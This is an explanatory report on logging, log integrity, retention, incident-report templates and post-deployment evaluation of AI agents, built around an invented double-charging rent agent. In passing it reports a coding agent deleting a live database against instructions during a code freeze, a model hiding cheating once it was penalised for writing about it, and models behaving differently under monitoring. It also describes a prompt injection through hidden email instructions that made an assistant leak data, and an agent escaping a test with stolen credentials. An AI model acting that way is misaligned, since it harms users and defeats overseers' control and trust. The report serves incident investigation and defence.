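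Ezell and colleagues list which records help investigate contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. They match user prompts and retrieved information only to contextual factors, and scaffolding logs only to system factors. Reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps can help with all three. This list seems too strict about inputs. An investigator can't tell that an agent overlooked a notice without seeing the notice, so diagnosing a cognitive error often requires the input as well as the output.

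Reasoning text is also less reliable than its place in the list suggests. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. An investigator can use the text to form a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis by rerunning the model. For instance, they could replay the rent task 100 times with the original time-out message and 100 times with a clearer one, then compare the number of repeated charges. This requires the same model version, settings, scaffolding and tool responses, so a developer that deletes an old model may make the test impossible even if it keeps every log.

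Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Public information was enough to identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor, but not to determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have done so and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. They would also want the change log for Copilot's defences, to judge whether the repair was adequate.

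### Making logs joinable

The property company, the developer and the payment service each hold part of the evidence about the rent agent. Matching their logs by time alone is risky. If the agent tried to charge the tenant every 31 seconds and the payment service's clock ran 31 seconds fast, each charge would line up with the next attempt. The first attempt would appear to have failed, and the last charge would appear to have no matching attempt.

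Companies can reduce this problem by synchronising their clocks and recording times in one time zone. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, an article on advice from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

Shared identifiers are a safer way to match records than timestamps. Each run and each tool call needs its own identifier, and any sub-agent that the main agent starts should record which run it belongs to. The web standard Trace Context already lets one service pass a 32-character trace identifier to the next with each request. If all three companies logged that identifier, an investigator could match their records even if their clocks were wrong. The standard also lets a service start a new trace for security reasons, in which case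 the service should log both the old and new identifiers.

A run identifier lasts for one task, while an agent identifier would persist across tasks and show who operates the agent. The payment service could then notice that the same agent had double-charged tenants of three landlords. The log would still need to record the configuration, because the operator can change the model without changing the agent's identifier.

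Identifiers help only when the agent presents them. An agent that has broken out of a test and is using a stolen password will appear in the victim's logs under the password owner's name. The victim has little more than times and network addresses, and the developer needs its own network records to compare with them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. The gateway can provide a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

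An identifier is also hard to use if every company stores it in a different field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracing requests through software, has conventions for generative AI that give standard names to fields such as the agent, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered and the tool call. In 2025 these conventions were still in development, so the names could change. They also leave out the contents of prompts, outputs and tool calls unless a company chooses to record them, because they may be sensitive. With the default settings, the property company might know that its agent had called the payment tool four times but not whom it had charged.

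The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes what logging systems should be able to do and how to organise information about events. It was at the draft stage in 2025.

### Making logs hard to alter

An investigator also has to know that the log wasn't changed after the incident. The agent itself could have changed it if the log is stored on a machine where the agent can edit files. In 2024 the NSA and allied agencies named secure storage and log integrity among four key factors in good logging.

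One common method links the entries in a chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a small change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth log entry, H is the hash function and hₙ is the new fingerprint. If someone deletes the third of the rent agent's four charges, every later fingerprint stops matching.

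A company that controls the whole log could rewrite entries and recalculate all the fingerprints. To make such changes detectable, it can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. The company then risks exposure if it rewrites entries covered by that fingerprint, and the outsider learns nothing about the conversations. This method doesn't prevent changes, and it can't show that the entries were accurate to begin with or that the company logged everything.

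### What the retention rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and notice substantial modifications. The article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

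Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this. These duties, like most others for high-risk systems, now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The rent agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so its owner could delete the log the next day without breaching either article.

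Keeping logs for six months is long enough for many failures. Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police after about two months. Some security incidents take far longer to find, up to 18 months according to the security vendor Blumira's summary of 2024 guidance from the NSA and its allies. That figure concerns intruders who try to stay hidden, so it probably overstates the delay for something like a duplicate payment, which shows up on a bank statement.

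Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers should keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This helps only if the underlying log still exists when the developer recognises the incident.

The practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are also voluntary, and may apply to deployers as well as developers. The fifth of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. It belongs to the response stage, as does stopping the unwanted activity, and the two can conflict. The document also recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. Shutting down such a machine may erase files and memory that exist nowhere else, so the developer would need to copy the evidence elsewhere first.

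The last three practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These audiences need different amounts of detail. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools and a redacted extract of the log. The company would keep the complete record for investigators who ask for it.

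Federal guidance on evidence is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

### Full logs, samples or a short window

Companies set their own retention periods where no law does. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

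Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day. Each run produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 2 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. Monitors flag 0.5% of runs, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. The table shows the results of the choice after two years, including its cost and the chance that the company still has the log of a particular unflagged run from 45 days ago.

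| Policy | Data stored | Monthly cost | Chance of having the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for two years | 1,460 TB | $29,200 | 100% |
| Everything for six months | 366 TB | $7,320 | 100% |
| A random 1% for two years | 14.6 TB | $292 | 1% |
| Everything for 30 days, flagged runs for two years | 67 TB | $1,340 | 0% |

Keeping everything for two years costs about a tenth of a cent per run, so storage cost is a poor reason to delete text, and privacy is a better reason to keep less.

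Storage costs rise quickly if the log includes images or saves the same text repeatedly. A browser agent that saves 200 screenshots of half a megabyte each adds 100 megabytes to the run's log, and storing two years of those screenshots would cost about $1.5 million a month. Repeated text can take up even more space, because a model typically receives the whole history of the task again at each step. If the 500,000 tokens arrive over 200 steps and the logger saves the full input every time, it stores about 50 million tokens, or 200 megabytes. The logger can avoid this by saving each new piece once and referring back to it.

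A random sample is useful for studying common behaviour but poor for investigating a particular complaint. It can also miss rare failures. In the earlier example, the property company's agent charged again after 140 time-outs. If each of these happened in a separate run, a 1% sample would contain 1.4 of them on average and would have a 24% chance of containing none.

US government agencies have kept detailed records briefly and simpler ones for years. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) describes a 2021 rule requiring agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours and other event logs for at least 30 months. The 72 hours gave analysts time to check whether an alert was real while limiting storage costs. The White House's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) has since revised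 how agencies measure their progress on collecting and keeping logs.

A company running agents could similarly reduce each run to a list of tool calls, with the time, amount, recipient and result of each. If each list took 20 kilobytes, the company could keep every list for two years in 14.6 terabytes, the same space as the full text of a 1% sample of runs. The lists would show that the agent charged the tenant again and how often the same thing had happened to others, though they wouldn't explain why.

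Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs them. They would also allow a longer initial period in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. This makes more sense than one period for all settings, because the company can identify the riskier ones without waiting for an alert.

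Logs are also much easier to store than to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one evaluation of AI agents that generated almost 13 million tokens. That is only about 52 megabytes, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 650 hours to read it. Their software, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses language models to label what the agents were doing and places the labels on a timeline with the agents' actions. Since the labels can be wrong, a reviewer can trace each one back to the original transcript, which would be impossible if a company kept only the labels.

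### Incidents that monitors miss

If a developer deletes every log that no monitor flags, it loses the record of any failure the monitors missed. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitors. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower classifiers examine flagged interactions more closely, and other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the fast ones missed. These periodic searches can cover only the logs that have been kept, so a developer that invents a better monitor in October can find July's failures only if it still has July's logs.

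Even with automated monitoring, people often notice problems first. In a cloud-services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of production incidents. Many of these reports may have concerned harmless faults, so the share may be quite different for harm caused by agents. It could well be higher for an agent whose every action looks normal. For example, a filter for dangerous content would not catch four polite, correctly formatted requests for rent.

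A complaint should therefore stop a log from being deleted, just as an automated alert does. This works only if the company can find the right log from what the person tells it. OpenAI lets users include a conversation identifier when they report a problem, so its staff can find the record directly. The tenant never spoke to the agent and has no such identifier, but a payment reference on the bank statement would work if the company had logged it. NIST, the NSA and CISA also recommend that organisations set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents.

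A company that keeps logs for 30 days can save the relevant log if the tenant complains after 20 days, but not if it first hears of the charges from a newspaper after 45. A refund or a disputed payment could trigger preservation earlier, because the payment service would learn of it before any journalist did.

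## What must a record contain to be matched to earlier tests?

A company that has saved an incident's log still has to find the relevant earlier tests. An exact match links the incident to a test with the same model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards. A category match links it to a test that involved the same behaviour or failure mechanism, such as repeating a payment after a time-out, even if the systems differed.

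### What each kind of match can show

With an exact match, the test result describes the system that later failed. If the test found the fault, the developer had a warning. If the system passed, either the test didn't cover the situation that arose in use, or it was too small or too badly graded to catch the fault. An investigator can also compare failure rates, as long as both rates use the same denominator.

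A category match can show whether anybody tests for a given kind of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) compared its own records with the cases in the InjecAgent benchmark by type of agent and by what triggers the failure. Such a comparison can reveal kinds of failure that a benchmark leaves out, but it can't show how the agent in any one record would have scored, because it uses no test results.

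Many matches are partial. In the invented rent case, the test and the deployment may match except for the payment tool, which rejected duplicate charges in the test but not in use. Recording which parts of the configuration agree, which differ and which are unknown is therefore better than recording only whether the two match.

Exact matches also become rarer with time. Suppose a configuration has four parts (model, system prompt, tools and safeguards) and each has a 5% chance of changing in any week. The chance that all four are still the same is 81% (0.95⁴) after one week, 44% after four weeks and 13% after ten. A company that accepted only exact matches would soon have very few, unless it reran its tests after each change.

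### Eight linking keys

Each key in the table has to appear in both the test records and the incident records, or it can't be used to match them.

| Linking key | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that answered, as well as the name requested | The test may describe an older model |
| System prompt | A version number and a fingerprint of the text | A change in the instructions looks like a change in the model |
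| Tools | Each tool's name, version and permissions | Nobody can tell whether the tested tool would have allowed the harm |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard's version and settings, and whether it was on | A test without safeguards seems to have exaggerated the danger |
| Test name and version | The test, its grader and the particular run | Two scores with the same name may come from different tasks |
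| Behaviour category | The label, the taxonomy and the taxonomy's version | Similar failures in different systems stay apart |
| Dates | When the test ran, when the configuration changed, and when the incident began, ended and came to light | Nobody can tell which version was running |
| Exposure | How many times the failure could have occurred | Nobody can compare the rates |

Deployers may not want to publish their system prompts, but they can publish hash fingerprints, which let an outsider check whether two prompts are identical without reading either. Many companies' software inserts the date or the user's name into the prompt, which would change the fingerprint, so the company should take the fingerprint before those details are added. The record also needs the prompt's version number, because fingerprints can't show whether two prompts differ by a comma or by a page.

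A test record should also explain how the test differed from real use. The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), suggests this as one way to show that results hold outside the test. In the rent case, if the record had included one line stating that the simulated payment tool rejected duplicates, the property company would have known what to check before connecting its own tool.

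### How a silent update breaks an exact match

A silent update changes a model without changing the name customers use for it. One such update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Suppose a developer tests the rent agent's model in March and sells it under a name that always points to the newest version. The property company starts using that name in April. In May the developer points the name to a new version, and the company's software keeps running as before. When the company reports the four charges in June, it gives the only model name it knows. Anyone who matches the report to the March test by name will link an incident involving the new version to a test of the old one.

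The mistake also distorts the rates. Suppose the old version charged again after 7% of time-outs and the new one after 21%, and the company's logs cover 1,000 time-outs with each. The pooled rate is 280 in 2,000, or 14%, which is wrong for both versions. The March test measured a rate of 7.5%, so it appears to have underestimated the problem by almost half, although it was accurate for the version tested. If the log had recorded which version answered each request, the company could have calculated a rate for each.

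A change to a tool can prevent an exact match even if the model and its instructions stay the same. For example, the payment provider might stop rejecting duplicate charges while the agent keeps sending the same calls to a tool with the same name. The company can log the tool's version number if the provider publishes one. Otherwise it can log a fingerprint of the tool's documentation, but this will miss undocumented changes. For those, the date of the incident is the best remaining guide, because the provider may be able to look up how its tool worked that day.

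Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a time-stamped record of model updates, further training, changes to safeguards and tool access, and approvals for deployment. An investigator with this record can often work out the configuration from the date alone. The date is not enough when a developer releases an update to some users before others, as developers often do, so the log of each run should still include the version.

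### What the reporting templates ask for

Few of these keys appear in the forms that companies fill in after an incident. The European Commission has published two such forms. It issued the first, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), for comment in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

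The second form covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form's fields as following the Code of Practice, which lists nine items. The table compares the two forms with the OECD's 29 criteria, CSET's proposed components for mandatory reports (as summarised by Sidhu and colleagues), and Sidhu and colleagues' own template.

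| Linking key | Commission: high-risk systems | Commission: general-purpose models | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product's software and firmware versions | "The model involved" | Optional | Through model and system cards | Required |
| System prompt | No | Only as an input in the analysis of causes | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Tools | No | Only as part of the model version | No | Not mentioned | Optional free text |
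| Safeguards | No | Failures and circumventions | No | Not mentioned | Optional free text |
| Test name and version | No | No | No | Only if a system card gives them | No |
| Behaviour category | Free text | Free text | Lists of causes and tasks | Type of incident | Free text and a list of causes |
| Dates | Start, end and detection | Start and end | First occurrence, optional | Timeline | Start, end and detection |
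| Exposure | No, only users affected | No | Breadth of deployment, optional | No, only frequency of harm | No, only people affected |

None of the five has a field for earlier tests. CSET comes closest by asking for system cards, which usually include some test results. The OECD has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, which a test designer could turn into a new test. The Commission's high-risk form includes questions about whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. A provider could mention a test in its answers but doesn't have to.

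The high-risk form resembles a form for reporting faulty products, with spaces for serial, batch and catalogue numbers. Its "model" field seems to be for the product model. This suits a medical device with built-in software, but works less well for a hiring tool that sends each CV to another company's language model, because the language model can change while the tool's software version stays the same.

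The form for general-purpose models is better in this respect because the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines "model" as whichever versions are relevant in context, and notes that versions can differ in their tools and safeguards. A careful developer would therefore specify the tools and safeguards, but it would still be possible to give only the model's name.

Companies that sign the Code must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and the results, of their safeguards, and, as far as they know, of how the model fits into larger systems. The EU's AI Office can ask for all of these, so it could obtain records of both the incidents and the evaluations, but it couldn't use the nine items to work out which evaluation belongs with which incident.

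Some of the most useful information also arrives late. The first report must cover only seven of the nine items. Companies can leave the analysis of causes, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards, until the final report, due within 60 days after they resolve the incident. They may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one. The form has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. The high-risk form has one, along with a reference number for the incident. Without that field and number, a database could easily count an update as a second incident.

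The OECD framework by Perset and colleagues has seven mandatory items: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A report can therefore be complete without a field for the date or the name of the system. Most people would mention both in the description, but matching software might miss them there, even though a human reader would find them. The OECD has a good reason to require so little. It wants anybody to be able to report, and someone whose account was emptied by an AI system can't be expected to know which version of the model was involved.

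Sidhu and colleagues provide the best fields for versions and dates. They also define the end date as the day the system returned to normal, whereas the Commission's "end" could mean the day the harm stopped or the day the system was repaired. In their monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues tell companies to log configuration settings and every change to them, but their reporting template has only an optional text box for the configuration. A company could therefore log all the details needed for matching without being required to report them all.

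Almost none of the forms record exposure, meaning how much a system was used. Four include questions about how many people an incident affected or how often the harm occurs, but the answers don't show the amount of use. The OECD's four levels of deployment, from pilot project to widespread, are too coarse for calculating an incident rate.

Sidhu and colleagues say templates differ because there is no consensus on what incident reports are for. A regulator that only wants to know which cases to investigate can use a short form. They also argue that a first report should ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide. That is a good reason not to ask tenants for linking keys, but it applies only weakly to developers and deployers, whose software could copy most of the keys from the log into a follow-up report.

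Only the test field would need much human effort. It could list the earlier tests that covered the behaviour and their results, with "none" as an acceptable entry. Developers may resist even this, because the entry could help somebody sue them.

### A record for the Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database (the live database that a working product depends on). The table shows a record filled in from the public account in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

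| Part of the record | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-2025-0061 | Known |
| Event | Agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes | Reported |
| Harm | Loss of real data | Reported |
| Dates | July 2025 | Month only |
| Model version | Unknown | **Missing** |
| System prompt | Unknown | **Missing** |
| Tools | The agent could run commands that deleted the database; its full access is unknown | Partial |
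| Safeguards | A code freeze and the user's instructions; no approval of each command; other controls unknown | Partial |
| Test name and version | Unknown | **Missing** |
| Behaviour category | Destructive action against instructions by a semi-autonomous coding agent | Inferred from the account |
| Exposure | Unknown | **Missing** |

This record can't be matched exactly to an earlier test. Somebody might find a published test in which a coding model ignored its instructions, but the record wouldn't show whether Replit's agent was using the same version of that model. It also doesn't show what enforced the code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. If the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, a test of how well the model follows instructions would be relevant. If there was also a technical block, the investigator would want to know how the agent got past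 it.

A category match is still possible. A developer could check whether it already has a test in which a coding agent can destroy data but has been told not to change anything. If not, the developer can write one in which deleting the data would make the agent's task easier, tell the agent that a freeze is in place, and count how often it deletes the data anyway. This would be a good use of the record, although it wouldn't show whether anyone had a warning before July 2025.

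Even an incident's category is uncertain. AIR uses the OWASP list of agent risks, which limits "tool misuse" to cases where the agent stayed within its permissions and has a separate category for the abuse of credentials and privileges. A curator would have to know what the agent had permission to do to choose between them, and AIR lists tool access as unknown in all 487 of its records.

Replit could presumably supply the model version, the system prompt's fingerprint and the agent's permissions. If the agent ran on another company's model, that company would have the most relevant test results. Exposure would be the number of sessions in which an agent could reach a production database while under instructions not to change it. One deletion in 200 such sessions would be alarming, whereas a rate of one in 2 million would mean the agent was far less likely to delete data, even though that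 one deletion still did harm.

### Matching by meaning

When records share no identifier, software can compare their meanings. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

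*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to help the editors of the AI Incident Database, who have to decide by hand whether a new report concerns an incident already on file. The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and set aside 475 reports for testing. Their software joined each report's title to its description, removed uninformative words and characters, calculated the embedding, and ranked all the known incidents by similarity.

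| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Embeddings, title only | 77.2% |
| Embeddings, title and description | 98.2% |

Russo and colleagues then trained the software on growing sets of reports, added in date order to imitate the database's growth. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 95.3%. It was lowest at the third of five steps, when the software had three times as much training data as at the start, so the results don't show the consistent improvement that they describe.

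These figures probably make the method look a little better than it is. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, whereas many new reports describe new events. The software ranks some existing incident first even when the event is new, so an editor also needs to know how often it would attach a new event to an old incident, which the study didn't measure. The software had probably also trained on other reports about the same events, since an average incident had almost five reports.

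Matching an incident to a test is also harder than matching two accounts of one event. News stories about the same incident usually share a company, a place and a victim, which makes their embeddings more alike. A test of simulated payments has no victim, and its description may not resemble a newspaper story about a tenant's missed loan payment.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method that addresses part of this problem by helping companies find past incidents relevant to a system they run now. Searching by vendor or tool name can return irrelevant incidents, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses. It can also miss relevant ones, because a company may have most to learn from an incident involving a model it has never used.

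The method, which the AI governance company Trustible developed, compares intended uses. Incident reports describe what went wrong and often barely mention what the system was for. Companies' own records describe the purpose but mix it with details about data handling and approvals. A language model therefore writes a plausible pre-deployment statement of purpose for the system in each incident, and a summary of the intended use alone for each current system. The software then compares the embeddings of the two texts, so an incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code can turn up for a company that uses a different coding assistant.

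Kornilova and colleagues report no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear how often the method finds the right incidents. They acknowledge that the language model may describe a system's purpose incorrectly. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the AI Incident Database, so an independent measurement of the method's accuracy would be useful.

To find tests, the language model would also need to summarise the mechanism of the failure, for example "repeats an action after receiving no confirmation", rather than the system's intended use. Intended use is the right thing to compare when a company asks what has gone wrong with systems like its own, but systems with different uses can have the same fault. The rent agent, for example, has the same fault as a coding agent that writes a customer's order to a database twice after a time-out.

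### False matches and misses

Matching can join unrelated records (a false match) or fail to join related ones (a miss). Exact matching can produce a false match when a model is silently updated, and a miss when the same model has two names. In category matching, errors depend mostly on how broad the categories are. The category "agent error" would join almost all records, while "charges rent twice after a 30-second time-out" would join almost none.

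Missed links and false links both distort judgements about tests, and they can cancel out in the total. Suppose tests gave warning of 40 out of 100 incidents, but the matching process misses 10 of those links. The tests then seem to have warned of only 30. If the process also links 10 other incidents to unrelated warnings, the total returns to the correct 40, even though a quarter of the matches are wrong.

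False matches are hard to avoid when there are many possible pairs. Suppose a developer has 500 incidents and 2,000 tests, which makes a million pairs, and 1,000 of those pairs belong together. A program that accepts 95% of the true pairs and only 0.5% of the others would still accept 4,995 false pairs along with 950 true ones, so only 16% of its matches would be right.

The developer would do better to have the program suggest the five most likely tests for each incident and let a person decide which ones match. Reviewing the resulting 2,500 suggestions at two minutes each would take perhaps two weeks. For a sample of incidents, the reviewer should also look through tests that the program didn't suggest, because checking only the suggestions can't show how many matches the program missed. Each accepted link should record whether the match is exact or by category, which keys differ, and who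 confirmed it.

### Permanent identifiers and changeable labels

Software security has a useful convention for such records. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets its own number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), while a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names the types of weakness. If experts later decide that a vulnerability belongs to a different type, they can change its label, and every document that cites the number still refers to the right vulnerability.

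*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) follows this model. Each record has a permanent identifier, made up of a year and a number, that the curators never reuse. The labels are separate from the identifier, and the rules that assign the OWASP codes have version numbers. AIR also lists the record that each of its 602 original candidates ended up in, so anyone can check how the curators merged duplicates.

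If AIR had instead named the Replit record TOOL-MISUSE-61, later information about the agent's permissions might lead a curator to move the case to another category. The curator would then have to either keep a misleading name or change it and break every existing link. The old category label and its date are still worth keeping, because a study that counted cases of tool misuse last year can't be repeated without last year's labels.

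Kornilova and colleagues explain why the analogy with CVE is limited. A flaw in code exists whether or not anyone is using the program. But a hiring model that reproduces the bias in its training data is doing what its developers trained it to do, and it causes harm only when somebody uses it to choose staff. Numbering model flaws the way CVE numbers code flaws would therefore leave out many failures that depend on how people use a system. Incidents, test runs and configurations have clearer boundaries, so it is easier to give them permanent identifiers and record the links between them separately.

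### Recording unknown values

An empty field could mean that there was nothing to report, that nobody asked, or that nobody knew. For 390 of the 487 records in AIR, the sources contain no information about whether a safeguard worked, and the curators treat the answer as unknown. Someone who read these gaps as "no safeguard worked" would conclude that safeguards had failed or been absent in at least 80% of cases, which the sources don't support.

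Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly requires companies to note in their reports any information they don't yet have. An official can then ask about it when the next update is due four weeks later. A separate mark for "withheld" would also help, since a regulator can demand a system prompt that a company is keeping secret but not one that nobody saved.

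Unknown values can also cause false matches. If 200 incidents and 50 tests all have "unknown" in the model version field, a program that joins identical entries will match each of these incidents to each of these tests, producing 10,000 matches that all look exact. The program should treat an unknown value as matching nothing, including another unknown value.

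## How can an AI system be evaluated after release?

Matching an incident to an earlier test can show whether the developer had a warning, but not how often the failure happens. Incident reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong and the failures that nobody noticed or reported. Post-deployment evaluation can include both, because evaluators decide in advance what to measure on the released system, how many cases to examine and how to label them.

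In the invented rent case, the property company could have checked 500 payments at random without waiting for a tenant to complain. It would then have had a 75% chance of finding at least one duplicate charge, and it would have known how many payments it had checked.

### What NIST learned from practitioners

In 2025 NIST held three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring. Rao and colleagues set out the results in NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), which sorts monitoring into six categories. The table adds an example of each for the rent agent.

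| Category | Example for the rent agent | A gap or barrier in NIST AI 800-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | How often does it charge the wrong amount? | Few reliable labels to check outputs against |
| Operational | How often does the payment tool time out? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do clerks read a charge before approving it? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
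| Security | Can an email trick it into sending a refund? | Models may behave differently when someone monitors them |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer law? | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Do more tenants fall into debt? | Harm too widely spread to show up in single incidents |

Human factors had the longest list of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

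Other problems affect every category. Participants said that they lacked trusted standards, that monitoring was expensive and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also had no settled view on how often to monitor or who should do it.

NIST AI 800-4 records these problems but doesn't prescribe solutions, although practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies. Their comments come from anonymous notes, so they show what practitioners worry about but not how common each problem is.

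### Grading a random sample of real use

The most direct method is to label a random sample of production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that the system handles:

1. Define the failure in writing, with borderline examples.
2. Choose what to count, such as messages, conversations, agent runs or users.
3. Draw cases at random from the logs of one configuration.
4. Have a grader, usually a language model, label each case.
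5. Have people check some of the labels.
6. Divide the number of failures by the number of cases, and correct for the grader's mistakes.

The rate of a problem can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure exposure, or how often ChatGPT could have responded badly. OpenAI separately estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in production traffic.

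A sample of real use can include situations that no test designer thought of, and it reflects how often each situation occurs. OpenAI warns that error rates on its pre-release tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, don't represent average traffic.

The sample can only include conversations that the developer keeps and is allowed to read. If some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, the sample won't represent their use.

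Random sampling is also inefficient when a failure can happen only in unusual circumstances. The rent agent double-charged only after time-outs, which made up 4% of payments. A random sample of 500 payments would contain 1.4 duplicates on average, while a random sample of 500 time-outs would contain 35. But to sample only time-outs, the company would have to know that they were risky. It could therefore check a small sample of all payments and a larger one of the situations it considers risky, then weight the results by how common each situation is.

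### What zero failures can show

Suppose the grader examines N random cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N, the solution is approximately p = 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 100,000 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a chatbot that handled 10 million conversations a day would fail about 300 times a day.

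The rule of three is slightly too cautious for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI evaluators, reports no false alarms in 20 cases and calculates an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 15% from the rule of three. Doctors have long used such limits for the risk of complications that haven't yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events don't mean zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

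The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If 100,000 messages come from 10,000 conversations, and a failure usually affects a whole conversation, the company has only about 10,000 independent cases and the bound is 0.03%. The bound also depends on the choice of denominator. A sample of 100,000 rent payments with no double charges would include about 4,000 time-outs, so it would show only that the agent double-charges after fewer than 0.075% of time-outs.

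The rule also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N. The count must also restart whenever a configuration change could affect the failure, so a company that updates its agent every week may never collect 100,000 comparable cases.

Some failures are too rare for any test of practical size to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proves that, for a given maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety. Production traffic lowers that rate by supplying far more cases than a developer could write. A stricter grader can also help by flagging borderline outputs, which are more common, but it then measures a milder problem.

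### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the company knows both, it can work back from the observed share of flags:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

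Suppose 10 conversations in 100,000 are real failures, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would produce roughly these results:

| | Real failures | Acceptable conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |

The grader classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly, but about 92% of its flags are wrong, and the raw count overstates the problem elevenfold. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

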